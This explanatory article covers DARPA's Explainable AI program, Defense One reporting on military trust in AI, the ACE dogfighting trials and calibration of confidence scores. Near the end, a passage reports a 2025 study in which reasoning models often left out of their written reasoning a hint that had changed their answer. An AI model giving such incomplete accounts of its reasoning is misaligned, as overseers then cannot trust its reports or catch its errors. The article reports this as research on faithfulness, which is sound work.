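# Patrick Tucker's reporting on DARPA's Explainable AI program and trust in military AI

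## Patrick Tucker, DARPA and the problem of AI that cannot explain itself

Patrick Tucker is the science and technology editor of Defense One, an American trade publication on defence. Much of his writing on artificial intelligence concerns whether pilots, analysts and commanders can rely on it, and how they would know. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, took up the same question in August 2016, when it invited proposals for a research program called Explainable Artificial Intelligence, or XAI, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The program was based on the idea that people would use machine-learning systems better if the systems explained their outputs. For this to work, the explanations have to improve people's understanding, and that understanding has to lead them to trust a system when it is right and doubt it when it is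 wrong. The armed forces then have to let that trust, or its absence, affect what they put into service.

### A technology reporter in the defence press

Before covering defence, Tucker spent nine years as deputy editor of *The Futurist*, according to Nextgov's author page, *Patrick Tucker*. He was also director of communications for the nonprofit World Future Society, according to his biography at the GLOBSEC US Foundation. His book *The Naked Future*, published in 2014 by Current, a Penguin imprint, is about what happens when software can predict what people will do from the data they leave behind. By then he had already written about AI, cybernetics and neuroscience, as AbeBooks' *Patrick Tucker* records, and had won prizes for fiction, which the Carnegie Council's *Patrick Tucker* lists.

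Tucker covers a wide range of subjects for Defense One. His author page there includes stories on quantum sensing, cruise-missile tests, Russian election meddling and robotic forklifts. He writes about AI as a news reporter, covering it when the Pentagon buys it, tests it or argues about it.

Defense One's readers are mostly officers, civilian officials, congressional staff and contractors who work in or around the Pentagon. The publication offers them access to insiders. For *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), Tucker drew on a conversation with Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, on an official at the AI company Anthropic, and on an unnamed former senior military official who had worked to deploy AI in combat settings. Other defence outlets pick up Defense One's stories, as when Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included its report on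 a failed targeting algorithm in a daily news digest.

Tucker's access to officials has drawbacks, though. Readers cannot check an anonymous source, and the former official in the March 2026 article was, by his or her own account, guessing that AI companies have perhaps one or two people on site to help military users. Trade reporters usually learn of a test from an official's speech, which leaves out the sample size and method. Money is also a concern, because Defense One sells sponsored articles and runs events, such as *The Case for Public Trust as the Core of AI*, a 2022 session with Tucker and Steven Rogers, a senior scientist at the Air Force Research Laboratory. A drone maker's promotion ran on the site beside Tucker's *Will airmen trust AI?* (2026). There is no sign that a sponsor shaped his stories. But the institutions he covers supply much of his information, and some are his publisher's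 customers, so his articles are better evidence of what officials believed and worried about than of how well a system worked.

### Why deep learning made explanation a military problem

Early AI programs could explain their answers to some extent. They applied logical rules to symbols that a person could more or less read, and they could print the chain of inferences that led to an answer. DARPA wrote in its solicitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), that these programs were expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Machine learning did far better because the software built its own internal representation of the data instead of relying on hand-written rules. DARPA therefore called the problem of explainability partly a result of AI's success.

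The problem is most extreme in deep learning. A deep neural network passes an image through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between the units, often millions of them, until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. An engineer can print every connection strength and still not find a reason such as "this is a truck because it has a cargo bed". Such a system is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but not its reasons for an output. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, wrote that a user submits a request and gets an answer, and that this is enough for many commercial purposes.

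DARPA thought there was a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The most accurate methods, especially deep learning, tended to be the hardest to explain, while simple decision trees were easy to explain but less accurate. In 2016 the agency wrote that there "is" an inherent tension between the two. Three years later David Gunning, who managed XAI, and his colleague David Aha wrote that there "seems to be" one. The graph of the trade-off in their paper *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) illustrated the idea without plotting any measurements.

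Accuracy alone did not reassure DARPA's leaders, because of the kind of mistakes these systems make. Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the agency, acknowledged that the best image classifiers were statistically better than people. But C4ISRNET's *DARPA works to ensure man can trust machine* (2017) quotes her as saying that when they err, "they are wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". The article gives the example of a drone feed in which the software mistakes a rake for an AK-47. Nobody can guess where a neural network will fail the way a supervisor can often guess where a tired analyst will.

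DARPA built the program around two users. One is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm that has searched more video, imagery and text than any person could. The analyst has to decide which items to report as evidence and which to pursue. Gunning and Aha write that this is hard because the algorithms raise many false alarms, their accuracy drifts as the world diverges from their training data, and a flagged item may support or contradict the analyst's hypothesis. "Analysts have to put their names on recommendations," Gunning told The Washington Times (2018), though they do not always understand why the software raised the flag. He added that a system trained on biased data will learn the bias. Without an explanation, the analyst can accept the flag on faith or redo the search by hand, which defeats the algorithm's purpose. If the software reports that it flagged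 a clip because two trucks appear to be loading cargo, the analyst can check the clip for that.

The other user is an operator who works with an autonomous system, such as a self-driving vehicle, and must decide how to use it on the next mission. Knowing why the vehicle turned left at one junction is of little use to the operator unless it helps predict what the vehicle will do at new junctions. DARPA pictured the operator reviewing the system's behaviour after a mission and then choosing which tasks to give it in future.

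An explanation tells a user why a system produced a particular output or how it generally behaves, and DARPA wanted both kinds. Gunning and Aha give the example of a picture of a cat. The existing classifier returns the label "cat" and a probability of 0.93. The explainable one returns the label along with the fur, whiskers and claws that led to it, and points to the feature in the image. Gunning and Aha also caution that a summary of a program's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation by itself, because the traces from older rule-based systems fell short of what users needed. Whether an explanation works depends on what the person can do after hearing it, so XAI needed experiments on people as well as new algorithms.

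### Trust that fits the machine

The 2016 solicitation set the goal that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because a program that only made soldiers trust AI more would raise their trust in bad systems as well as good ones. DARPA wanted users to be able to answer questions such as "when do you fail" and "when can I trust you", according to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016), which drew on the agency's launch material.

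Researchers often call the goal calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in a given situation warrants. If an image classifier is right 95 percent of the time over desert and 60 percent of the time over snow, an analyst who accepts its desert labels and checks its snow labels has calibrated trust. An analyst who knows only that its accuracy averages a little under 80 percent, and relies on it to that degree everywhere, trusts it too little over desert and too much over snow.

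Breaking Defense (2017) argued that if software is too opaque or unpredictable, its users will switch it off and work by hand, and that they cannot then answer a cyberattack in microseconds or coordinate a defence against a massed missile strike. Something similar happened on a small scale in a DARPA test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, where at least one pilot turned the assistant off before it could help, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

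Too much trust in a machine can kill people. *The Devil You Know* (Clark and McLemore, 2019) opens on 23 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, when a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over northern Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the returning jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers acted on the classification. The Patriot was not a deep-learning system, so the danger of deferring to a machine predates black-box AI, and better explanations may not be enough to remove it.

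Users can rely on a confidence score instead of an explanation to decide how much to trust a system only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. This property of the software is distinct from calibrated trust, which is a property of the person using it. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One report from December 2021, describes an algorithm that was right about a quarter of the time in new conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence.

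Explanations can mislead in a similar way, because a plausible one may have little to do with how the system reached its output. A fluent explanation for a wrong answer could leave a user worse off than no explanation. DARPA's solicitation allowed such explanations, since the approaches it welcomed included software that would observe a black box from outside and "rationalize" plausible explanations of its reasoning. Gunning and Aha's account of trust requires more of the user than reading an explanation. They write that to judge when to rely on a system, a person has to explore how it decides and performs, especially in boundary cases, and how an adversary could fool it.

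What the military wants is also ambiguous. According to DARPA's *ACE* page, the aims of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a later DARPA program on trust and dogfighting, include methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust". Calibrating trust increases it only when people start out trusting a system less than it deserves.

### AI Next and the three waves

Explainability soon became part of a much larger plan. On 7 September 2018, DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced a campaign called AI Next at a symposium for the agency's sixtieth anniversary. DARPA (2018) put the investment at more than $2 billion over several years, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* quoted Walker as calling it a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan". The money covered both existing and new programs. Defense One's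 *DARPA kicks off $2B AI initiative* listed XAI, by then more than a year old, among the existing ones. The announcement gave no separate figure for explainability.

DARPA justified the campaign with a history of AI in three waves. The first, from the 1960s, used handcrafted rules for narrow tasks. In the National Press Foundation's *An Inside Look at the Agency Funding the Pentagon's Next-Generation Technology*, John Everett, then deputy director of the DARPA office that ran XAI, compared it to tax software, which is a long series of if/then questions. He said such programs "don't handle surprises too well". The second wave, from the 1990s, was statistical learning from large amounts of data, as in face recognition. DARPA complained that it needs a great deal of good training data, does not adapt when conditions change, offers few guarantees of performance and cannot give users explanations.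 DARPA hoped to bring about a third wave of systems that would recognise a new situation and adapt to its context.

This history is tidy, and it served to justify a budget, but newer AI doesn't fit it neatly. The large language models that the Pentagon rushed into use in 2025 and 2026 belong to the second wave because they learn statistically from huge amounts of data, yet they handle context far better than the pattern recognisers of 2018 did.

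Explainability had a modest place in the campaign. DARPA listed five areas of work and put explainability in the last, next-generation algorithms, alongside common-sense reasoning. The other four were automating Pentagon business such as security-clearance vetting, making AI more robust, securing it against attack, and reducing the power and data it needs. One of the campaign's three main tasks was to analyse how contemporary AI works inside, but Walker said this was partly to obtain the performance guarantees that safety-critical systems need, which engineers can pursue without explaining anything to a pilot.

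DARPA's *AI Next* page now marks the campaign as complete, but the agency has continued to work on the problem. In 2023 it launched AI Forward, an initiative on future directions for AI in national security. The office behind it aimed for systems "we can trust with our lives and not be foolish to do so" (DARPA, 2023). A newer program, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated reasoning because machine learning alone remains difficult to explain and verify, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*.

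### Tucker's articles on explanation and trust

No article by Tucker on XAI itself or on AI Next has come to light. Defense One's site has a short news item on XAI, *New project wants AI to explain itself* (2016), and the 2018 item on AI Next already mentioned, but nothing connects either to him. Both are in the site's Defense Systems section, and the 2016 item links to the website of Defense Systems, a separate trade publication where it probably first appeared. Other reporters covered XAI at the time. A slide of press clippings in a briefing by Gunning lists 2017 articles by Steven Melendez, Richard Waters and Dan Robinson, among others.

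On trust he has written much more. This selection, which leans towards recent years, keeps to articles under his byline:

- **October 2024**, *White House issues AI guidelines for national-security agencies*: a memo requires agencies to monitor and reduce the risks AI poses to privacy and other rights.
- **October 2024**, *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*: a report warns of the risks to civilians when the military adopts commercial tools.
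- **June 2025**, *Declining public trust in AI is a national-security problem*: government customers are getting more visibility into AI models while the public's trust in AI falls.
- **Early 2026**, *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy*: the department plans to spread AI through the armed forces, starting with seven projects.
- **Early 2026**, *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on "the same baseline"*: the department's research chief maintains that its ethics principles still hold.
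- **March 2026**, *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots; it's worse human judgement*: people who lean on language models may stop checking them.
- **September 2026**, *Will airmen trust AI?*: the Air Force's plans depend on whether its people will accept AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own.

The June 2025 article comes closest to DARPA's original idea. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's government business, recalled the long-held belief that such models would always be a black box, and said the company's newer ones produce a detailed "chain of thought", a written account of the steps towards an answer. Tucker himself judged that explainability, along with control over data and computers, was becoming a baseline requirement for AI in government, and that "giving users more agency builds trust". The article offers no test of whether the displayed steps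 are the ones that produced the answer, or of whether analysts who read them catch more errors. By September 2026 the emphasis had moved. The summary line of Tucker's article on airmen lists new doctrine, training and permissions, but not explanation, as what it will take to make leaders and operators comfortable with agents.

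## What the Explainable AI program built and what it found

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA published its solicitation for XAI on 10 August 2016, and the next day Gunning briefed researchers who might bid. His slides listed the questions a user should be able to answer, including when to trust a system, why it did one thing rather than another, and how to correct its errors. DARPA did not expect every team to achieve all of this. A basic system would explain individual decisions, and a better one would also show its overall strengths and weaknesses. The solicitation acknowledged that letting users correct mistakes was beyond most machine learning of the time, and the slides counted it as "extra credit".

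DARPA set two test areas, data analysis for analysts and autonomy for operators. In the first, a system classifies events in a mix of video, images and other data, and the agency wanted problems whose explanation was not obvious from the video alone. In the second, a system learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions in a simulator and coming to prefer those that earn the most reward. Teams chose their own test problems for the first 18 months. Gunning and Aha list StarCraft II, Atari games, driving simulators, pedestrian photographs and videos of people cooking. These problems are stand-ins for military work, so a good result on one does not show how well an analyst or a pilot would do.

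Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. This is why AFCEA counted 12 university and corporate teams, while Gunning and Aha write of 11 developer teams. Of the 11, three worked only in the autonomy test area, five only in data analysis, and three in both. Neither count includes the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the systems for the government. The grants were large for university work. One team received $7.1 million over four years, according to Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*.

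IHMC's researchers reviewed what psychologists and philosophers of science had written about explanation, collected cases of people explaining complex systems, and drew up criteria for a good explanation. DARPA also wanted them to build a computational model to predict how well an explanation would work.

### Three ways to explain a model

In the strategy that DARPA called deep explanation, researchers change a neural network, or add to it, so that it produces reasons along with answers. One method trains a second network to write a sentence about what the first one recognised. In an example DARPA showed in November 2017, the system labels a photograph as a downy woodpecker and adds that the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown. A birdwatcher can check that description against the photograph, but the second network learns to write sentences that suit the picture and the label,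 and this training doesn't guarantee that the first network relied on the red spot. Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, tried to tie explanations more closely to the network's activity. Its team matched individual units inside the network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that when the system called something a bicycle, it could name the concepts whose units had been active.

Interpretable models are designed so that people can follow their reasoning directly. One of the solicitation's examples was the Bayesian rule list, which other researchers had already used to predict strokes. The method learns a short list of if-then rules from patient records, and a doctor reads down the list until a rule fits the patient. That rule is the reason for the prediction, so the doctor needs no separate explanation. Photographs are harder to handle this way, because no short list of rules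 about pixels can identify a truck. The University of Texas at Dallas team used richer models built from logic and probability to recognise activities in video, and let users correct the model or add background knowledge.

Model induction leaves the black box as it is and works out a simpler model of its behaviour from its inputs and outputs. Gunning's example in Scientific American was to cut up a picture of a cat and feed the pieces to the network one at a time. A common version of the idea covers patches of an image in many different combinations, records how the classifier's probability p changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results:

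p ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is 1 when its patch is visible and 0 when it is covered. The patches with the largest weights contributed most to the answer. Gunning told AFCEA about a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolf photographs and none of the husky photographs had snow, so the classifier had learned to look for snow. A user who sees that the snow patches have the largest weights can predict that the system will call a husky in snow a wolf. The weighted sum is an approximation that holds only for images close to the one the software divided into patches.

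Charles River Analytics, a research contractor, looked inside the network for concepts a person would recognise. Its software then removed and restored those concepts to see how the output changed, and built a causal model from the results. The team first demonstrated the method on software that detects pedestrians.

### Did explainable models have to be less accurate?

DARPA funded all three strategies so that developers could choose how much accuracy to give up for explainability. It also hoped to make models easier to explain at any given level of accuracy.

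One result suggests that explanation can raise accuracy. In his slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Matt Turek, who ran the program in its later years, described a Berkeley technique called guided zoom. It compares the part of an image that the classifier relied on with the evidence that the classifier used in training. If the two do not match, the software can change the answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on a set of bird photographs, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft.

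These gains are small, and they came from adding a check to a deep network that remained as hard to interpret as before. They show that explanation tools need not reduce accuracy, but not that a model simple enough for a person to follow can match a deep network. In July 2021, Turek's graph of the trade-off was still labeled "notional", as it had been in 2016. Plotting real data would require measuring explainability, which the program held must be done through experiments on people.

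### From explanation to trust

The program expected explanations to improve the user's mental model, meaning their understanding of the system. This would lead to appropriate trust, and then to better performance by the user and the system together. In IHMC's diagram of the process, an explanation may at first produce trust or mistrust that the system does not deserve, but this should give way to appropriate trust as the user learns more.

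Each link needed its own measure, because a user can enjoy an explanation without learning anything from it. Gunning and Aha describe these:

| What the evaluators wanted to know | How they could measure it |
|---|---|
| Is the user satisfied with the explanation? | The user rates how clear, complete and useful it is |
| Does the user have a good mental model? | The user describes the system and predicts what it will do in new situations |
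| Does the user perform better? | The evaluators score the user's decisions on the task |
| Is the user's trust appropriate? | The evaluators check whether the user accepts good recommendations and rejects bad ones |

The experimental design called for four conditions. Participants would use the explainable system with full explanations, partial explanations or no explanations, or they would use a standard black-box system. The comparison with the black box matters because a team might have made its model less accurate in order to explain it. If people did better with explanations than without them but worse than with the black box, the explainable system would be the worse choice.

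### The Oregon State experiments

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested the link between explanations and people's mental models of an AI agent. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied computer science or taken an AI course. The participants watched the agent play a simple war game. Its tank sat between four quadrants and had to attack something in one of them every turn.

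The agent chose whichever action had the highest expected future score. To make that choice explainable, the researchers had trained it to predict six kinds of reward and penalty separately, such as damage to an enemy fort or to a friendly one. The value of taking action a in situation s was the sum of the six predictions:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

The bars for the six parts let a viewer see, for instance, that the agent passed over a target because it predicted that attacking would hurt its allies. A second kind of explanation, the saliency map, highlighted the features of the game that most affected each prediction. Of four groups of participants, one saw the bars, one saw the maps, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 turns, participants predicted the agent's move, then saw the move and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in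 writing how the agent made its decisions.

People who had seen both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who had seen neither. The bars also showed that the agent expected penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, a flaw left over from training, when it had sometimes fired at random. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

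Prediction went much less well. Accuracy varied widely from turn to turn, and no group improved during the session. On three turns, the people with both explanations predicted worst and the people with none predicted best. Some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen, while those with none used a simple rule that happened to be right, such as expecting an attack on the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

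So the explanations helped people describe the agent but did not reliably help them predict what it would do. Prediction matters more to an operator deciding what to delegate on the next mission. However, the experiment used a toy game and university participants, most of them experienced gamers, and Anderson and colleagues warn that 14 turns at eight minutes a turn may not have been enough for people to learn the agent's habits.

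The team later gave people a procedure for using the explanations. In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (2021), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues borrowed the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s for learning from exercises. Participants watched an agent play a game based on StarCraft II. At set points they wrote down what they thought should happen next, watched what happened, and explained why, using a diagram of the future moves the agent had considered. A comparison group had the same diagrams but no procedure.

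The people who followed the procedure averaged 13.2 reports of flaws in the agent's reasoning, against 6.3 in the comparison group. They found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Both groups had the same explanations, so the difference came from the procedure. Alan Fern, who led the Oregon State team, said in the university's account that good tools are "only part of the story". The experiment does not show how well people would have done with the procedure but no explanations, which an armed force would want to know before paying for explainable software.

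### What the program concluded

By July 2021 the teams' studies had involved about 12,700 participants, according to Turek. About 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon's crowdworking site, and researchers guided the other 1,900. The first finding in Turek's summary is that users prefer systems that explain their decisions over systems that give decisions without explanation. This was the least demanding test in the program, since people may well prefer explanations that don't improve their judgement.

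He also found, more usefully, that explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were especially valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting them could make performance worse, as it seems to have done at some turns of the Oregon State game. Measures of an explanation's effect could also change over time, so a single session may give a misleading result.

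The finding about wrong answers is the most encouraging for DARPA's original idea, because analysts need explanations to catch errors. But explanations take time and attention on every case, and nobody knows in advance which cases the AI has got wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggested letting users ask for an explanation when they want one, but a user who is wrongly confident in the system may not ask.

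Few of the reported results concern calibrated trust directly. The Rutgers University team explained a classifier's answer by showing training examples that resembled the case and others that did not. Gunning and Aha report that with familiar kinds of images, these explanations let users calibrate their trust in the system's predictions. In a later study with GE Healthcare, the team showed radiologists examples of chest images with and without a collapsed lung. Turek reported that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. This is good evidence that they understood the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether they would have overruled it at the right moments.

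In Berkeley's work on self-driving cars, letting users give the car advice as written rules raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did. In his slides, Turek presents the higher trust as an improvement. He adds that the advice made the car safer, and if it did, some of the extra trust was deserved.

The evidence behind Turek's list is also uneven. The slide gives no effect sizes and cites a report on the first phase of evaluation from May 2019, when the teams were still working on problems they had chosen themselves. This evidence supports general lessons about when explanations help, but it doesn't show which of the 11 systems worked best. DARPA had planned to compare them on common problems in the second phase.

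In 2016, an unsigned Defense One item on the program said that trust in autonomous systems depends on their ability to explain themselves. The program's results support a weaker claim, that some explanations help some users on hard tasks, especially when users have time and a procedure to follow. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a project page from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still called explainable AI essential to appropriate trust a year after the program ended.

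### Explanations since the program ended

Tests on people doing their normal work have found less benefit from explanations than many laboratory studies have. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a test at Feedzai, a financial technology company, where fraud analysts judged real past transactions. The researchers knew which transactions had been fraudulent, so they could score every decision. Some analysts saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw an explanation from one of three popular methods, LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter, which estimate how much each feature of a transaction contributed to the prediction. None of the three improved the analysts' decisions. DARPA's solicitation had used LIME as its example of model induction, and a fraud analyst sorting alerts does much the same job as the intelligence analyst DARPA had in mind.

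Many explanation methods are never tested this way. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, the researcher Ashley Suh worries that developers call systems explainable without testing them on the people who are supposed to understand them. XAI's requirement for human experiments was therefore unusual, and may be the part of the program most worth copying.

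Language models have made explanations easy to get, because a chatbot will justify any answer on request. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to read a model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations raised their trust without calibrating it, in DARPA's terms, because people became more confident in answers that were no more accurate.

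In 2025, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan told Tucker that "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before it answers, offered a way out of the black box. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are now old, and the rates may differ in newer ones. As with the woodpecker caption, a reader can check the stated reasons and still miss the one that decided the answer.

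Jeff Druce, a scientist at Charles River Analytics, has worked on applied AI for nearly a decade. In *Speed Alone Won't Bridge the AI Trust Gap* (2025), an article in the electronic warfare magazine JED, he described military AI systems that generate complex courses of action almost instantly but whose users cannot see the reasoning behind them. He thought adoption might now be delayed because people were not yet ready to use such systems effectively.

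## How operators come to trust a machine too little or too much

Operators form a view of a machine whether or not it explains its output. Defense One has covered three experiences that can leave them trusting it too little or too much: flying with it (May 2019), reading the confidence score on its display (December 2021) and getting used to asking it questions (March 2026). Tucker wrote the March 2026 article, but his authorship of the other two is unconfirmed, so their judgements are best credited to Defense One.

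### Robot wingmen and the argument from chess

Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* reported the start of ACE, DARPA's dogfighting program. The Pentagon expected fighter pilots to fly alongside armed drones and act more like team captains than traditional pilots. ACE would begin with dogfights and move on to simulations of a pilot commanding several drones against enemy drones. Throughout, DARPA would measure how much pilots trusted the AI. A pilot who distrusts the AI will keep watching it and have little attention left for command, while one who trusts it too much may not notice that it is about to fly into the ground.

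The program grew out of the Third Offset Strategy of 2014, in which the Pentagon bet that people paired with machines would outfight machines alone. Bob Work, the deputy defence secretary who championed it, thought authoritarian rivals would turn to full automation because they did not trust their own people. Defense One called the strategy a gamble but found support for it in freestyle chess, in which players may use computers during the game. It credited the computer scientist Kenneth Regan with finding that teams of people and computers beat either playing alone. It said even mediocre teams beat the best solo players of either kind.

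This evidence was probably out of date by 2019, because it comes from a period when chess programs still made strategic mistakes that a person could catch. Programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, top-level games nearly always end in draws, and it is hard to see what the person adds.

Some arithmetic shows how a good partner can become a handicap. Suppose the machine gets a share e of decisions wrong. The person corrects a share c of those errors, but also spoils a share f of the machine's good decisions. The team does better than the machine alone only if

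e × c > (1 − e) × f

To improve on a machine that is wrong 20 percent of the time, a person must be more than four times as likely to fix a wrong decision as to overturn a correct one. If the machine is wrong 1 percent of the time, the person must be more than 99 times as likely.

Air combat favours the human more than chess does. Chess players see the whole board and the rules never change, whereas a pilot faces hidden enemies, jamming and situations missing from the training data, so the machine may err far more often. The pilot's job in ACE also differed from that of a freestyle chess player, who checks the program's moves. DARPA wanted the pilot to leave the flying to the AI and run the wider mission. The later history of chess therefore doesn't refute the Pentagon's strategy, but the game no longer offers the "reassuring clue" that Defense One found in it.

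### How ACE measured pilots' trust

Questionnaires can record how much pilots say they trust an AI, but usually only after the flight. ACE's researchers looked for signs of trust in pilots' behavior. Colonel Dan Javorsek, a former manager of the program, outlined one method in his slides, *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022). A pilot does a mission commander's task during a semi-automated dogfight while a helmet-mounted device tracks the pilot's eyes. A pilot who keeps looking up from the task to check on the AI presumably doesn't trust it much.

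The University of Iowa ran flight tests for the program. Its test pilots flew in an L-29 jet trainer with cockpit sensors that recorded their physiological responses, according to *Automating Flight Control*. The AI generated control inputs but did not fly the jet directly. Researchers wanted to know whether pilots would trust the AI or take over the controls, Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat* reported.

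In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) put nine pilots through nine live-flight scenarios. The pilots managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it and their mental workload, and validated these measures against traditional trust ratings. They could follow signs of trust in real time, but they left it to future work to classify that trust as appropriate, too much or too little. That requires knowing how reliable the agent is as well as where the pilot is looking, since a pilot who never checks the agent may still be right to rely on it if it works well.

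ACE partly funded a later experiment with a system for directing pilots' attention. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, found that with the system, pilots performed better on their other tasks, trusted the AI more and had a lower mental workload. The better performance is a gain, at least in an experiment where the AI only appeared to control the aircraft. The extra trust is a gain only if the pilots had trusted the AI too little before.

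### From a 5–0 win to a real cockpit

ACE became famous for the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020. Eight teams entered AI agents, and the winner beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Javorsek attributed the win to better aiming and decision-making. In Nextgov's *Machine Beat Man in DARPA’s AlphaDogfight Trials. Now What?*, he said the real goal was to create human-machine teams. He compared working with an AI to riding a horse, another mind that beginners mistake for "a biological motorcycle."

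Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology quotes ACE's manager as saying that, whoever won, the trials were "all about increasing trust in AI". Watching an AI win every round may well increase pilots' trust, but it is a poor way to calibrate that trust, because they learn nothing about when the AI loses.

DARPA and the Air Force then put AI in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16. In 2023 it fought a mock dogfight against a piloted F-16, with people aboard who could take over. When DARPA confirmed the flights in April 2024, the military did not say which side had won, according to GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone*. The next month the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A for an hour as it manoeuvred within 1,000 feet of a piloted F-16 at more than 550 miles an hour. Fortune (2024) reported that he had seen enough to trust the AI to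 decide whether to launch weapons in war, but seeing it fly well is weak evidence of how well it would choose when to kill someone.

Javorsek's slides cite an estimate that it would take 275 million miles of driving to show that a self-driving car is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The estimate uses a statistical rule that testers need about 3/r miles without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below r per mile. The United States has had roughly 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, which gives 275 million. By the same rule, showing that an AI pilot has fewer than one fatal failure per 100,000 flight hours would take about 300,000 hours without one. In 2022 the Air Force had one test aircraft for AI pilots and ACE was about to add two more, but Javorsek wanted full squadrons.

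He also saw a trade-off like the one behind XAI. Traditional autopilots are predictable and easy to explain but never do anything new, whereas deep reinforcement learning can produce new tactics that are hard to explain. He favoured hybrids that use rules for explainability and learning for performance.

Distrust is just as hard to judge without a record of the machine's performance. According to The War Zone, the pilot who switched off a DARPA cockpit assistant was convinced that it would endanger him. His distrust was justified if he was right.

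### Right a quarter of the time, confident at 90 percent

An operator without long experience of a system may rely on its confidence score. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a test in which that score was far too high. Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, said that an experimental program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor at an oblique angle. Testers then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, which was almost directly overhead. Its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", but its confidence was 90 percent.

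Engineers call a system brittle if it performs well in the conditions it was trained for but fails when they change. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, blamed this on training data with too many images of one kind. Carmakers can fix the problem by collecting more images, but the armed forces cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle, so researchers increasingly generate artificial images from real ones.

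The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once in the test, though Defense One called the change "a subtle tweak". Simpson's account doesn't show which change caused the failure. The article also presented the result as a reminder that enemies can fool AI with false data, although no enemy was involved. The figures are one general's spoken recollection. He gave no sample size, and "accurate" could mean the share of detections that were right or the share of missiles that the program found.

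If he meant detections, then when the program marks 100 objects as missiles with 90 percent confidence, 75 of them are errors, while an operator who believes the display expects 10. An operator who acts on anything above 80 percent confidence will act on all 100.

In a well-calibrated model, 90 percent of the outputs with a confidence of 90 percent are right, and likewise for every other level. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is its expected calibration error. Engineers sort a model's n predictions into M groups with similar confidence. For each group, B₁ to B_M, they compare the accuracy with the average confidence, and then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

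ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

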